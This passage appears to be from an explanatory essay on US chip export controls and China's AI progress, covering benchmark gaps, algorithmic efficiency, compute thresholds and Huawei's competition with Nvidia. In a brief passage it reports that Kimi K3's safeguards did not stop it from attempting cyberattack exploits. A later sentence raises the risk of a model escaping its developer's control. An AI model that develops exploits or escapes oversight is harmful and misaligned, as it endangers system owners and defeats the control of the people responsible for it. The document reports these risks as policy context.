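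CAISI used nine tests in five subjects, including some whose questions were not public. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. The gap was much larger on CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, where V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. One likely reason is that developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of the government that imposed the controls, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and published its method.

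Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures suggested that China was catching up quickly. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' preferences and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

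The Next Web (2026) reports that in March the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. The difference of less than 3 per cent can be misleading, because on Arena's scale it means users would choose the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The scores also depend on what users ask, and most questions do not involve a month's worth of research or a cyberattack. CAISI's eight-month figure is a better guide to difficult work, though it predates Kimi K3.

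Chinese developers say that limited access to computing power has held them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. In the paper on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computing power in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

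The complaints grew in November 2026, when BIS restricted remote access. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag American ones by up to nine months. A nine-month gap would be one month longer than the one CAISI measured in April and three times as long as some people believed it was after Kimi K3.

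### Better algorithms and fixed limits

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

If that pace had continued, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in October 2022 would have taken about 1.3 × 10^23 in December 2026, a 76th as much. The reduction would be 12-fold at the slowest rate in the range and about 1,000-fold at the fastest. BIS has kept the main TPP limit at 4,800 throughout. The 12 million TPP limit on remote access would also become less restrictive, since a training run that takes a year on 757 H100s today would take six months on the same chips by the summer of 2027.

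BIS could lower its limits to offset this, but would then restrict more ordinary chips.

Defenders of the controls reply that better algorithms also help whoever has more chips. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and a new method makes training four times as efficient. The Chinese company can then train a model that used to need four times its computing power, but the American company keeps its lead because it can train one that used to need 40 times the Chinese company's computing power.

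*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives some experimental support for this reply. It found that much of the measured progress came from methods that save more computation at larger scale, and that small training runs had gained much less. If so, a country with fewer chips would get less from the same discovery, though DeepSeek's results suggest that a shortage also encourages engineers to look for savings that competitors with more chips have neglected.

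The reply fits a policy of keeping the United States ahead. It fits less well with BIS's original aim of keeping AI out of Chinese weapons design, because a model that can help design a missile remains just as useful when an American company has a better one.

### From capability to risk

The best-known criticism of using computing power to judge danger is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued that rules like the 10^26 threshold would probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between computing power and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

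Hooker argued that small models often overtake large ones. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, an older model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion weights. By the usual formula, Falcon had taken about five times as much computing to train. Hooker added that developers can improve a finished model with little extra computing, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer, and that a limit on training does not account for these improvements. She preferred thresholds that change with the technology and combine computing power with other measures of risk.

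In *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter. A regulator can calculate it with little effort before anyone knows what a model can do, and use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler would not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. A threshold that catches some harmless models does limited damage if a follow-up test clears them.

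That defence works for a rule about models but poorly for the chip controls, because a licence review does not lead to a test of any model. In one respect, though, Hooker's criticism applies less to chip controls than to a limit on training. A model that reasons for longer needs more chips to run, so a shortage of chips limits that kind of improvement too.

A model's danger also depends on how its developer releases it. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Moonshot also planned to publish the weights, which would let anyone run the model on their own computers. A company with the same number of chips could have built stronger safeguards or kept the weights private.

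The chip controls do not apply to American developers, because the need for a licence depends on where a chip is going. SpaceX needs no export licence to put more than a million H100s' worth of chips in Tennessee, and BIS does not ask what models it trains there. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China's armed forces from using advanced AI, but it means the controls do not address the risk that a model trained on the largest concentration of computing power in the world might help a terrorist or escape its developer's control.

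### Slower progress or faster substitution

Chris McGuire makes the firmest case that the controls work. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its restrictions. Epoch AI's estimates support his claim about Huawei.

In 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other newly restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had received a fifth of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, they would have obtained the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, five times what Huawei will make. This rough estimate probably overstates the loss from the controls, because some Nvidia chips still reached Chinese companies through smuggling and rental, but the loss would have to be far smaller to be unimportant.

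Nvidia says the controls mainly helped its competitors. Jensen Huang called them "a failure" in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. By the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips had fallen to 34 per cent, and Huawei's had reached 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

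Huawei can gain market share without supplying more computing power, because its customers can't buy the alternative. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) shows the limits of that gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so Huawei could nearly double its chip output in 2026 and still fall behind that growth.

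Both sides can be right because the United States restricts two different things. Its limits on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, while its limits on memory and chipmaking machines make it hard for Huawei to supply them. Nvidia's complaint is about the first policy, and most of the evidence that Huawei is struggling reflects the second. The added customers may matter more in the long run, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find the faults in its software. Epoch AI thinks this could help Huawei improve the software, although the process has barely begun.

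Nobody can measure the effect of the chip thresholds alone, because too much else changed at the same time. China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022. Its developers trained on legally bought H800s, smuggled chips and rented ones, so the rules had much less effect on them at first than the published limits suggest. Part of the fall in Nvidia's sales also came from Beijing's own resistance to imports, which included a ban on buying the H20, according to the Institute for Progress.

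The steady gap of about seven months doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI development either, because there is no comparable case without them. Without the controls, China might have caught up, or the gap might have been the same because American companies had more money and started earlier.

The next year will not provide a clean test of the chip rule's effect. In the same month that BIS restricted remote access to chips, American AI companies were cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes remote access and distillation as methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. If their models fall further behind in 2027, the chip rule may be only part of the reason.
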